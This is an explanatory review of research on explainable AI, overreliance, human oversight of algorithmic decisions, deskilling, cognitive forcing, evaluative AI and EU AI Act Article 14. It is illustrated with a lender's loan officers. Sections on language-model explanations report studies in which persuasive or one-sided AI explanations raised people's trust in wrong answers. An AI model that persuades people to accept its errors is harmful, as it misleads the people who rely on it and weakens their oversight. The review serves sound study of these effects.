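If proxy tasks and subjective ratings predicted how accurate people's decisions are, researchers could safely use them instead. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of meals. The question for each meal was whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right for 75% of the meals, explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

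The researchers analysed results from 183 people who did a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real one. These people knew the true fat content and had to guess what the AI would decide. Another 102 people made the decision about fat themselves, and 65 of them had explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people guessing the AI's decision | 62% | 38% |
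| Preferred by people making their own decision | 37% | 63% |
| Own decisions right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results from the proxy task favoured the photographs, but people doing the real task preferred the ingredients. The photographs were significantly better at helping people catch errors, although the two formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Across both formats, explanations raised accuracy to 74%, from 68% with the AI's recommendations alone and 46% without the AI. People would have scored 75% by always following the AI's recommendations.

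Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because people have to study the AI's explanation to guess its decision, but can skip it when making their own. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making real decisions, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people doing the proxy task had. Talking may have made them think harder about the explanations.

This is awkward for participatory design, because workshops and interviews also ask people to study an explanation and talk about it. Loan officers might give sensible reasons for preferring one panel in a workshop, then hardly look at it with six applicants waiting. The lender would still learn things from the workshop that it couldn't learn from accuracy figures, such as a professional rule against comparing cases. But to find out which panel leads to better decisions, the lender would need a separate test under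 ordinary time pressure.

The ability to predict a model's output is an equally poor guide to whether explanations improve decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, like the lender's formula. Some people saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. It used either two inputs or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave nearly identical predictions, so that only the presentation differed.

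People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-input black box. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people using it.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A repeat with 750 new people and prices scaled down to the American average had the same result. The likely cause is too much information on the screen, since the difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better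 when they had written down their own estimates beforehand.

These results weaken only part of Rudin's case for readable models, since regulators and developers can still inspect such models for faults. But the lender shouldn't assume that officers who see the formula will notice when it doesn't fit an applicant. For the hotel worker with eight one-year contracts, a note that the form counts only the current contract would probably help more than showing the three weights.

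### Explanations that increase agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies reporting that explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. In a study of loan defaults, people with the AI closed about two-thirds of the gap between their own performance and the AI's. An explanation could produce results like these just by persuading people to accept the AI's answer more often.

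Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They tested 1,626 people on judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and on logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some people saw its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the most influential words. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument based on a test-preparation book.

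All the groups with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% without help, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the standard explanation. None of the explanations significantly improved scores over showing just the AI's answer and confidence on any of the three tasks.

The overall figures obscure two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right (raising p) and less accurate when it was wrong (lowering q). On book reviews, however, people with explanations were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of those mistakes were easy to see, so people may have learned to ignore the AI.

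The researchers tried also highlighting evidence for the opposite answer, either every time or only when the AI was unsure, and replacing the software's highlights with an expert's. Neither change significantly improved accuracy, so poor explanations weren't the only problem.

Bansal and colleagues used a stricter comparison than Buçinca and colleagues, whose comparison group saw a recommendation without any confidence figure. Explanations can seem useful compared with a recommendation alone but add nothing once people also see the AI's confidence figure. If the lender can show reliable confidence figures, it should test its panel against them.

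People may also be getting less out of explanations than they could. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses earlier experiments on detecting deceptive text and judging sentiment, and estimates how well people could have done by making the best use of everything they saw. By this estimate, explanations could raise accuracy by roughly 10% on one task and 15% on the other, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, mostly by helping people use information in the text itself. For deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation did improve decisions in practice.

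### Making it easier to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that one reason people accept wrong advice, even when it comes with an explanation, is that checking takes effort. If reading the explanation is about as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking much easier.

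In five experiments, 731 people were asked to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real, and a simulated AI recommended the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation was usually a highlighted path to the exit it recommended. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance |
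|---|---|
| Highlighted path in an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighted path in a hard maze | Less |
| The same path written out as "left, up, right" | No clear change |
| Highlighted path that turned blue after crossing a wall | None left, among 15 people |
| A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Less |

In the hard mazes, people with highlighted paths were also more accurate than people who had only the AI's recommendation. The written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. The directions didn't help, which supports the idea that the effort needed to use an explanation affects whether it helps.

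The blue path is less impressive than it looks, because software that can tell when a path crosses a wall can reject the path before anyone sees it. The interesting cases are errors that a person can recognise but the software can't.

Fok and Weld generalise this, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare mazes to a class of computing problems that take very long to solve but have solutions anyone can check quickly. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI shows a path, the person can quickly accept good answers and spend their effort on the bad ones. The person and the AI can then do better together than either would alone, even if the AI is the less accurate of the two.

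Feature attributions usually don't let people verify an AI's answer, because they describe how the model reached it. Suppose an AI wrongly says that a film review is positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The sentence is a believable reason for the answer, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. If the AI instead says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the line in an encyclopedia that says so, the same form of explanation does let people verify the answer.

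An obviously bad explanation doesn't help people much in judging an AI's answer. The AI may have reached the right answer for a poor reason, so rejecting the answer could be a mistake, and a person who doesn't reject it still has to solve the problem themselves.

Small changes to a task can remove the benefit of an explanation. If people have to identify the nearest of three exits, a path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that showing paths to all three exits would help.

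Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies in support. In 24, the explanations did not allow verification, and none clearly helped the team do better than both the person and the AI alone. In three of these, the team did better than both, but it also did so without explanations. In the remaining five results, the explanations allowed verification and the team did better than either partner. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. One of the five successes is a quiz experiment that also seems to appear in Bansal and colleagues' paper, which Fok and Weld co-wrote. That paper lists it among the studies in which adding people made the AI's performance worse.

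The argument counts against much of what a lender might show its officers. No explanation can let an officer verify that an applicant will default next year, because that depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. But officers can check for some errors, such as an outdated debt record, in seconds if the panel puts the recorded debt beside the latest bank statement. A chart attributing −3 points to debt would make the outdated figure look important without revealing the error.

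Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions. They accept that explanations may be more useful for finding faults during development, for audits, or for learning something new from a model that outperforms people.

### When people and AI do better together

Individual experiments differ so much that it helps to look at many of them together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, they divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread between people. On this scale, called Hedges' g, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

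People with AI did much better than people alone (0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better partner |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing an option or estimating a number | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
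| With an explanation | −0.25 |
| Without an explanation | −0.21 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one study, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the same researchers used the same set-up to test detection of fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The participants could barely recognise fake reviews, and they also couldn't tell when the AI was wrong about one.

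The lender should therefore find out how well its officers predict repayment without the score before it designs anything. If they are less accurate than the formula, asking them to review every score will probably make the decisions less accurate. They may still be much better at something narrower, such as noticing that a record is out of date.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, whether compared with the better of the two alone or with people alone. They suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI. That may go too far, because their analysis recorded only whether there was an explanation. A maze path that anyone can check would count the same as a chart of attributions. The analysis also compared different experiments, and those with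 explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

An organisation can have good reasons to keep people involved even if average accuracy falls. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of radiology, where people might prevent a few rare but disastrous errors. Where the law requires a person to decide, the fair comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and the people using AI did better.

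### Tests with language models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The main 2024 finding therefore holds for the newer systems, based on almost entirely different studies. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so most of this research still can't show whether the people added anything.

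Experiments in which the AI explained itself now show larger gains over people working alone than experiments without explanations, which they did not in 2024. Language models could be explaining things better than charts do. They could also be more persuasive, since people who follow an AI that is better than they are will also do better than they would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory, and do not report a similar benefit when they compare people using AI with whichever of the two does better alone. Crowdworkers also gained less from AI than other participants did. Many of the best-known experiments on explanations recruited people online, so professionals may do better than those results suggest.

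Experiments on language models' explanations mostly confirm what Bansal and colleagues found. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People who saw only the predictions were already fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

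Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who can't check a model's answers. They gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation and judged whether each answer was correct.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Judgements correct |
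|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 53% | 60% |

As Bansal and colleagues would predict, the argument for the answer increased trust in right and wrong answers alike. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are less clear-cut, since people shown the model's full reasoning made just as many correct judgements. The two groups made different kinds of mistake, and a two-sided explanation would suit a lender that worries most about following bad scores. But with so few people, a gap of six points in rejecting wrong answers is weak evidence. The AI was also wrong far more often than most organisations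 would tolerate, and people who meet an error only once in 50 cases may behave differently.

The main result that doesn't fit is the LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where explanations from a language model took people well past the model's own accuracy of 60%. The formula shows how this happened:

| What people saw | p | q | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
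| The model's answer | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.485 |
| The answer and the language model's explanation | 0.892 | 0.475 | 0.725 |

The explanations made people agree more with the model's right answers and helped them recover from its wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on the same kind of test, possibly because their participants needed less help. In a pilot, unassisted people got 67% of a different set of LSAT questions right, much better than people in the newer experiment who saw only the model's answers.

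A supporter of the verification argument could say that the language model's explanations let people check the logic. But Fok and Weld had classified Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations as ones that don't allow verification. If researchers can decide only afterwards whether an explanation allowed checking, the argument will be hard to prove wrong. To test it properly, researchers could have independent judges rate how easy each explanation is to check before the experiment begins.

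Giving people evidence they can inspect seems to help them use language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw sources for an answer relied less on wrong answers and more appropriately on right ones. The effect presumably depends on the sources being good, since people can't check an answer against a broken link.

Software developers face the same problem when they review code written by AI agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the verification argument to a change in how a program retries failed requests. An agent can write a convincing paragraph about why the change prevents overload, but a test that fails if the change doesn't prevent overload is more useful to a reviewer. A long change with weak tests may take so much effort to check that reviewers accept it without checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory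 would predict.

People and language models can achieve complementarity, meaning they perform better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model, which had received recommendations from a standard planning algorithm. They scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better of the human-only and AI-only conditions (0.484). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, so the gain may have come from the advice itself.

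Other attempts have failed to combine people's strengths with those of a model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tests rules for choosing between a person's answer and a model's. On one set of 717 items, Claude Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time, and the best rule only matched that. An ideal rule, which always picked the right answer if either the person or the model had it, would have reached 70.4%. People were therefore right on many of the items the model got wrong, but none of the rules reliably identified when to use their answers.

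## Keeping human judgement in decisions made with AI

If nobody can reliably tell when a loan officer's judgement is better than the model's score, the lender may wonder why it still needs officers. Defenders of keeping a human in the loop (a person who makes the decision or can change it) give four main reasons: people have knowledge the model lacks, someone has to answer for the decision, applicants want a person to hear them, and people who stop making decisions may lose the ability to make them. Each argument has some force, but they support different jobs for the officer, not all of which involve reviewing every score.

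### What people know that the model doesn't

The officer may know that an applicant changed jobs for better pay, or that eight yearly contracts at one hotel amount to steady work. The formula has no input for either fact, so the first argument's premise is true. But the officer also has to use such knowledge in the right cases, and Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people usually can't do this.

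Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green then reviewed research on how people behave when overseeing algorithms. American judges often override risk scores, typically to detain people whose scores favoured release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

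People do sometimes catch an AI's errors. Green mentions an evaluation of a tool that scores reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Experience also seems to help a little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about tutoring, tutors shown a wrong AI suggestion made the wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with about 76% for laypeople.

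Green would rather fix an algorithm that leaves out something essential than rely on people to override it. The lender could fix the hotel worker's case by asking for total time with an employer. But it can't ask about facts that nobody foresaw, and an officer's knowledge is most useful when such facts matter.

### Who answers for the decision

People reasonably want a person to answer for a refusal, because a person, unlike a formula, can appear in court or lose their job. But the officer who confirms a score has very little control over what produced it. Analysts chose the inputs, managers set the pass mark, and a vendor may have built the system. Green worries that human oversight lets these people pass the blame to frontline staff.

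In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the chief denied that the technology had failed. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but puts most of the responsibility on the chief and the vendors, who had decided that the police should use such a system.

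Courts have also relied on human judgement as a safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular. If a score may not change any sentence, judges have no use for it, and if it does change sentences, the court should ask whether it is good enough to do so.

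Accountability is therefore a better argument for naming a responsible manager than for having an officer review each score. The lender's head of credit could answer for the formula without reading any applications. Green wants government agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval.

### Being heard by a person

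Green cites research finding that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. A refused applicant with unusual circumstances also has a practical reason to want a person to listen, because the form has no place to explain them.

The person who hears the applicant must be able to change the decision. An officer who glances at the score and clicks "agree" gives the applicant no hearing, and may also take the decision outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. Green adds that when human review is a right available only after the decision, the applicant has to know about it, ask for it and wait while the refusal stands.

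The person who hears an applicant's objection does not have to make the decision. If the applicant's debt was recorded wrongly, it may be enough for an officer to correct the record and run the formula again, but this is not enough for an applicant who objects to the formula itself.

### Whether skills fade

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes three ways in which AI can damage people's skills. Deskilling is losing an ability, which is a risk for an experienced officer. Never-skilling is failing to develop it, which is a risk for a trainee. Mis-skilling is learning the system's mistakes, and it could affect either of them if, for example, they came to believe that a short time in a job always means an unsteady income.

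The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before this, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

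Besides the AI tool, the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025) suggested that the heavier workload could be to blame. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no figures on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

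Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Lost skill might explain this, but so might busier doctors or different patients. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without the tool. If so, the doctors had picked up a bad habit but might still have had the skill.

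A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), compared 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period using a similar AI tool, over 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the tool and 27.2% afterwards. The study's margin of error excludes a fall as steep as the Polish one, though the two studies counted different growths. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. That final rate was not significantly higher than their starting rate once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the final period, so this group's result is less certain.

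Evidence about people who are still learning is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. Outside medicine, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pattern in controlled experiments where AI improves people's immediate performance but leaves their later unaided performance the same or worse. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once the AI was removed. These people may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with, but the lender would still be wise to have trainees judge some applications before they see a score.

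### When people make decisions worse

Organisations usually adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though deciding whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Green cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described this kind of checking as an impossible task in 1983.

If a score is right 95% of the time, loan officers who wrongly override 5% of the correct scores and fix 20% of the incorrect ones add nearly five errors for every one they remove. Some of those errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, and the officer's involvement does not help them.

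This problem affects more decisions than it did when Green surveyed the policies, because AI now outperforms people at many more tasks. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a 2026 article on medicine, points to a growing number of studies in which AI, either alone or assisting doctors, outperforms doctors working without it. Adding a doctor to the AI does not always help. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone.

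Supporters of automation also have an answer to the argument about skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* observes that keeping a weaker worker involved builds skill through practice but reduces output in the meantime. If the system rarely fails, the skill gained may not be worth the lost output.

Automation is easiest to justify when decisions are frequent and similar and the organisation can check the results. The case is weaker where conditions have changed, since a formula that is 95% accurate in one region may do much worse in a tourist area with yearly contracts. Accuracy also covers only what a system predicts. A pretrial risk score leaves out considerations that a judge has to weigh, and a lender can't use a default score to decide whether it is fair to count years in the job. A lender with a very good formula could reasonably stop asking officers to review routine scores and have them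 handle doubtful records, unusual applications and appeals instead.

### Making people think first

Officers need to think about those cases, but a recommendation on the screen makes it easy not to. A remedy from medicine, called cognitive forcing, interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. A doctor might have to complete a checklist, pause before diagnosing, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

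In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing designs with AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. Some participants saw this advice immediately. With the cognitive forcing designs, others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

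| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people working without the AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its advice immediately found the ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for those in the forcing designs. This loss offset most of the accuracy gained when the AI was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the lender couldn't use this experiment to choose between them.

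Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that people who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. So loan officers in a design workshop might well vote for the panel that leads them to miss the most AI errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited, using a questionnaire on how much people enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the difference between them appeared mainly in the harder task of also choosing the best replacement.

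Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may also make experts stubborn. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of AI advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023), who also surveyed research on human explanation, considers cognitive forcing an improvement but not a large enough one. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. On this view, cognitive forcing only makes Bluster pause before speaking, and the explanation still covers only the option the machine prefers.

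Miller proposes building tools like Prudence and calls the approach evaluative AI. The tool may narrow the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The person chooses which options to examine and sees the evidence for and against them. In Miller's example, a doctor examines a mark on a patient's skin. The tool reduces seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor selects a common skin cancer. The location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while the uneven shape, itching and recent colour change count against it.

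Miller draws on research into how experts decide, including a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller therefore doesn't want tools to suppress intuition, which experts use well.

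At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Their preference is a weak guide to what they would use at work, where Prudence takes more effort. Miller accepts that people might ignore the evidence as they ignore explanations. He thinks the approach best suits important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable. Recommendations may work better for decisions made at large scale.

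### One application, two designs

Suppose an officer has to decide on the applicant who earns $50,000, owes $20,000 and has been in the job for a year. The officer knows that the applicant changed jobs for better pay.

| | Deciding first | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The officer sees only the application | The officer sees only the application |
| The officer's first step | Writes down "approve" | Asks about the possibility that the applicant will repay |
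| What appears next | "Refuse", with a score of 5 and its attributions | Evidence for and against repayment, with no recommendation |
| The officer's last step | Keeps "approve" or changes it | Weighs the evidence and decides |

In the first design, the officer has to choose between their own judgement and a score that contradicts it, while the second lets them set aside the one piece of evidence that doesn't fit this applicant.

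Le and colleagues calculate such evidence with a measure called weight of evidence. For the possibility that the applicant will repay, it is

weight of evidence = log(share of repaying borrowers with this fact ÷ share of defaulting borrowers with it)

A positive number is evidence for repayment and a negative one is evidence against it. The lender would calculate these numbers from its past loans instead of from its formula. The figures below are invented.

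| Fact about the applicant | Among those who repaid | Among those who defaulted | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns at least $50,000 | 60% | 40% | +0.41 |
| Owes at least $20,000 | 30% | 45% | −0.41 |
| Less than two years in the job | 20% | 40% | −0.69 |

The total is −0.69, which halves the odds of repayment. If 90% of past borrowers repaid, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, a chance of about 82%. If an officer ignores the job history because of the better pay, the two remaining facts cancel out and the chance returns to 90%. Le and colleagues allow for this kind of adjustment, giving the example of a doctor who ignores the thick hair in a photograph of a patient's skin.

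The calculation assumes that the three facts are independent within each group of borrowers, and it covers only people the lender approved. Such a panel could also mislead an officer who doesn't know that 90% of borrowers repay. Most of the evidence counts against this applicant, so the officer might refuse the loan even though the applicant will very probably repay it. With only two possible outcomes, evidence for one is also evidence against the other, so the method has less to offer here than when a doctor is comparing three diagnoses.

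### How evaluative AI has done in tests

Le and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of this approach with two common alternatives. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price.

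| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% |

People who saw all the evidence took no longer than the others, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Hiding the recommendation was not enough by itself, because people often couldn't tell which price the evidence was for. But evidence can mislead people as badly as a recommendation can. In a follow-up experiment, the evidence for one expensive house strongly favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw evidence on all three prices chose medium.

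The AI was wrong about half of the houses, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, those who saw all the evidence would get at most 73% of the houses right, and those who saw a recommendation would get at least 74%. People might well behave differently with a better AI, but the lender should still test evaluative AI at the error rate its officers face.

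*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. All the groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present, and seemed to need even less when an explanation was added. People who explored the evidence needed roughly as much as those without help, but took about 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for those who saw only a recommendation.

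Benk and Miller call the lower standard a hidden bias, and it would matter to a police analyst who might accuse the wrong person. But in their puzzles, people without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so the recommendations moved people closer to a neutral standard. People who knew more about the task shifted just as much, but the participants were members of the public, so this doesn't show how professionals would react.

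Miller helped to run both experiments, and neither involved people doing their own jobs. Researchers have begun to apply the approach in medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool for skin cancer images, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses the approach in a long clinical case study.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, its text of that part of the Act, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

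- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The EU postponed the part of the Act that includes Article 14, which applies to credit assessment from 2 December 2027. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias between a system's providers and the organisations that use it. This division matters more to a lender that buys a score than to one that builds its own formula. A vendor can warn loan officers about automation bias, but only the lender decides how many applications they must review in an hour.

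Warning people about automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention cognitive forcing or evaluative AI, though a provider could use either to meet its duties.

For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But this rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it might not cover a case like the Detroit arrest.

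Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. The lender could mix past applications with known errors into its officers' ordinary work and count how many errors they correct. It should also count how many correct scores they overturn.

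## How much say affected people get

Organisations that claim to involve affected people may mean anything from sending them a leaflet to giving them most of the votes. In lending, a loan officer who can override a score has some control over the decision. The applicant usually has none until after a refusal, and an ordinary appeal rarely changes the scoring formula. A lender could involve applicants much earlier by asking them whether years in the job should count, or whether it should score people at all.

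### Arnstein's ladder

The usual scale for comparing claims about participation comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens over the result. The examples about the lender here are invented.

| Rung | What people get | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | A brochure lists some applicants as "advisers" |
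| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed failings | Refused applicants attend a budgeting class |
| 3. Informing | Information, with no way to answer back | A letter explains the score |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions | Applicants fill in a survey about the letter |
| 5. Placation | A chance to give advice, which others can reject | Two applicants join a board of ten |
| 6. Partnership | Power to negotiate | Applicants and managers must agree on changes to the formula |
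| 7. Delegated power | Most of the votes | Applicants hold most seats on the committee that approves the formula |
| 8. Citizen control | Full control | Borrowers run the lender |

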